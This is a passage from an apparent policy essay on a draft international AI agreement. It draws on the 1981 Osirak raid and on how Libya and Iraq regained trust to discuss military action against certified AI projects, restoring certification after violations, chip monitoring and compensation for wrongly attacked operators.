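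The closest precedent for attacking a certified project is Israel's raid of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and that the raid was self-defence. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had reported that its safeguards there were working satisfactorily. On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and said Iraq was entitled to redress. But the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, and Iraq received no compensation.

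Israel's suspicion had some basis, since Iraq's leaders were interested in nuclear weapons. Defenders of the raid argue that it closed off the plutonium route to a bomb. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in a 2011 article based partly on Iraqi sources, argued that before the raid Iraq had been drifting, without a firm plan, towards the ability to build nuclear weapons, and that the raid pushed it into a determined secret programme. The IAEA failed to detect that programme before the 1991 war. A government that bombs a monitored data centre could likewise face an unmonitored one a few years later.

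### Getting certification back

Article XII also requires an action to end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips or other equipment involved, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. The draft doesn't specify who certifies on the coalition's behalf. If the Executive Council has to do so by consensus, a member that launched the attack could refuse to certify that its rival has stopped. Inspectors should make this certification, with the small panel available for disputes.

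Two nuclear cases show how differently states can regain trust. Libya disclosed its secret programme in December 2003 and handed over its equipment, and by September 2008 the IAEA had returned it to routine inspections. Iraq had no banned stockpile to hand over in 2003, yet the Security Council did not end the UN inspectors' mandate until June 2007, or lift its restrictions on Iraq's civil nuclear work until December 2010. Politics explains some of the difference, but Libya also had equipment to surrender and documents to show, and a state that has lost its records can't regain trust that way.

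After a proven violation, an AI agreement could require the state to declare the hidden run, the people and chips involved, and every resulting model. Inspectors would check the declaration, and the state would then have to pass a year of complete checks, rather than the three months suggested for a lapse without a violation. Inspectors could never be certain that every copy of the model was gone. But using a copy on a large scale would take many chips, so close monitoring of chips would limit what the state could do with it. The restored certificate should therefore cover only what the chips are doing now, not whether copies survive.

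If an innocent project has been attacked, its missing chips and destroyed logs should not count against it. Inspectors would still have to start from their last verified count before the attack, so that the operator can't claim the attack destroyed chips it had already moved. The attacker should pay for the damage, and the agreement should set up a fund in advance, since Iraq's experience after 1981 suggests that a right to redress achieves little without one.

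Restored certification must also make a state safer, or no state will work to regain it. In 2011, less than eight years after Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that persuading Libya to disarm had been a way of preparing to invade it. NATO intervened because of a civil war, not Libya's nuclear record, but a government deciding whether to admit to a hidden AI project would probably remember Gaddafi's overthrow.
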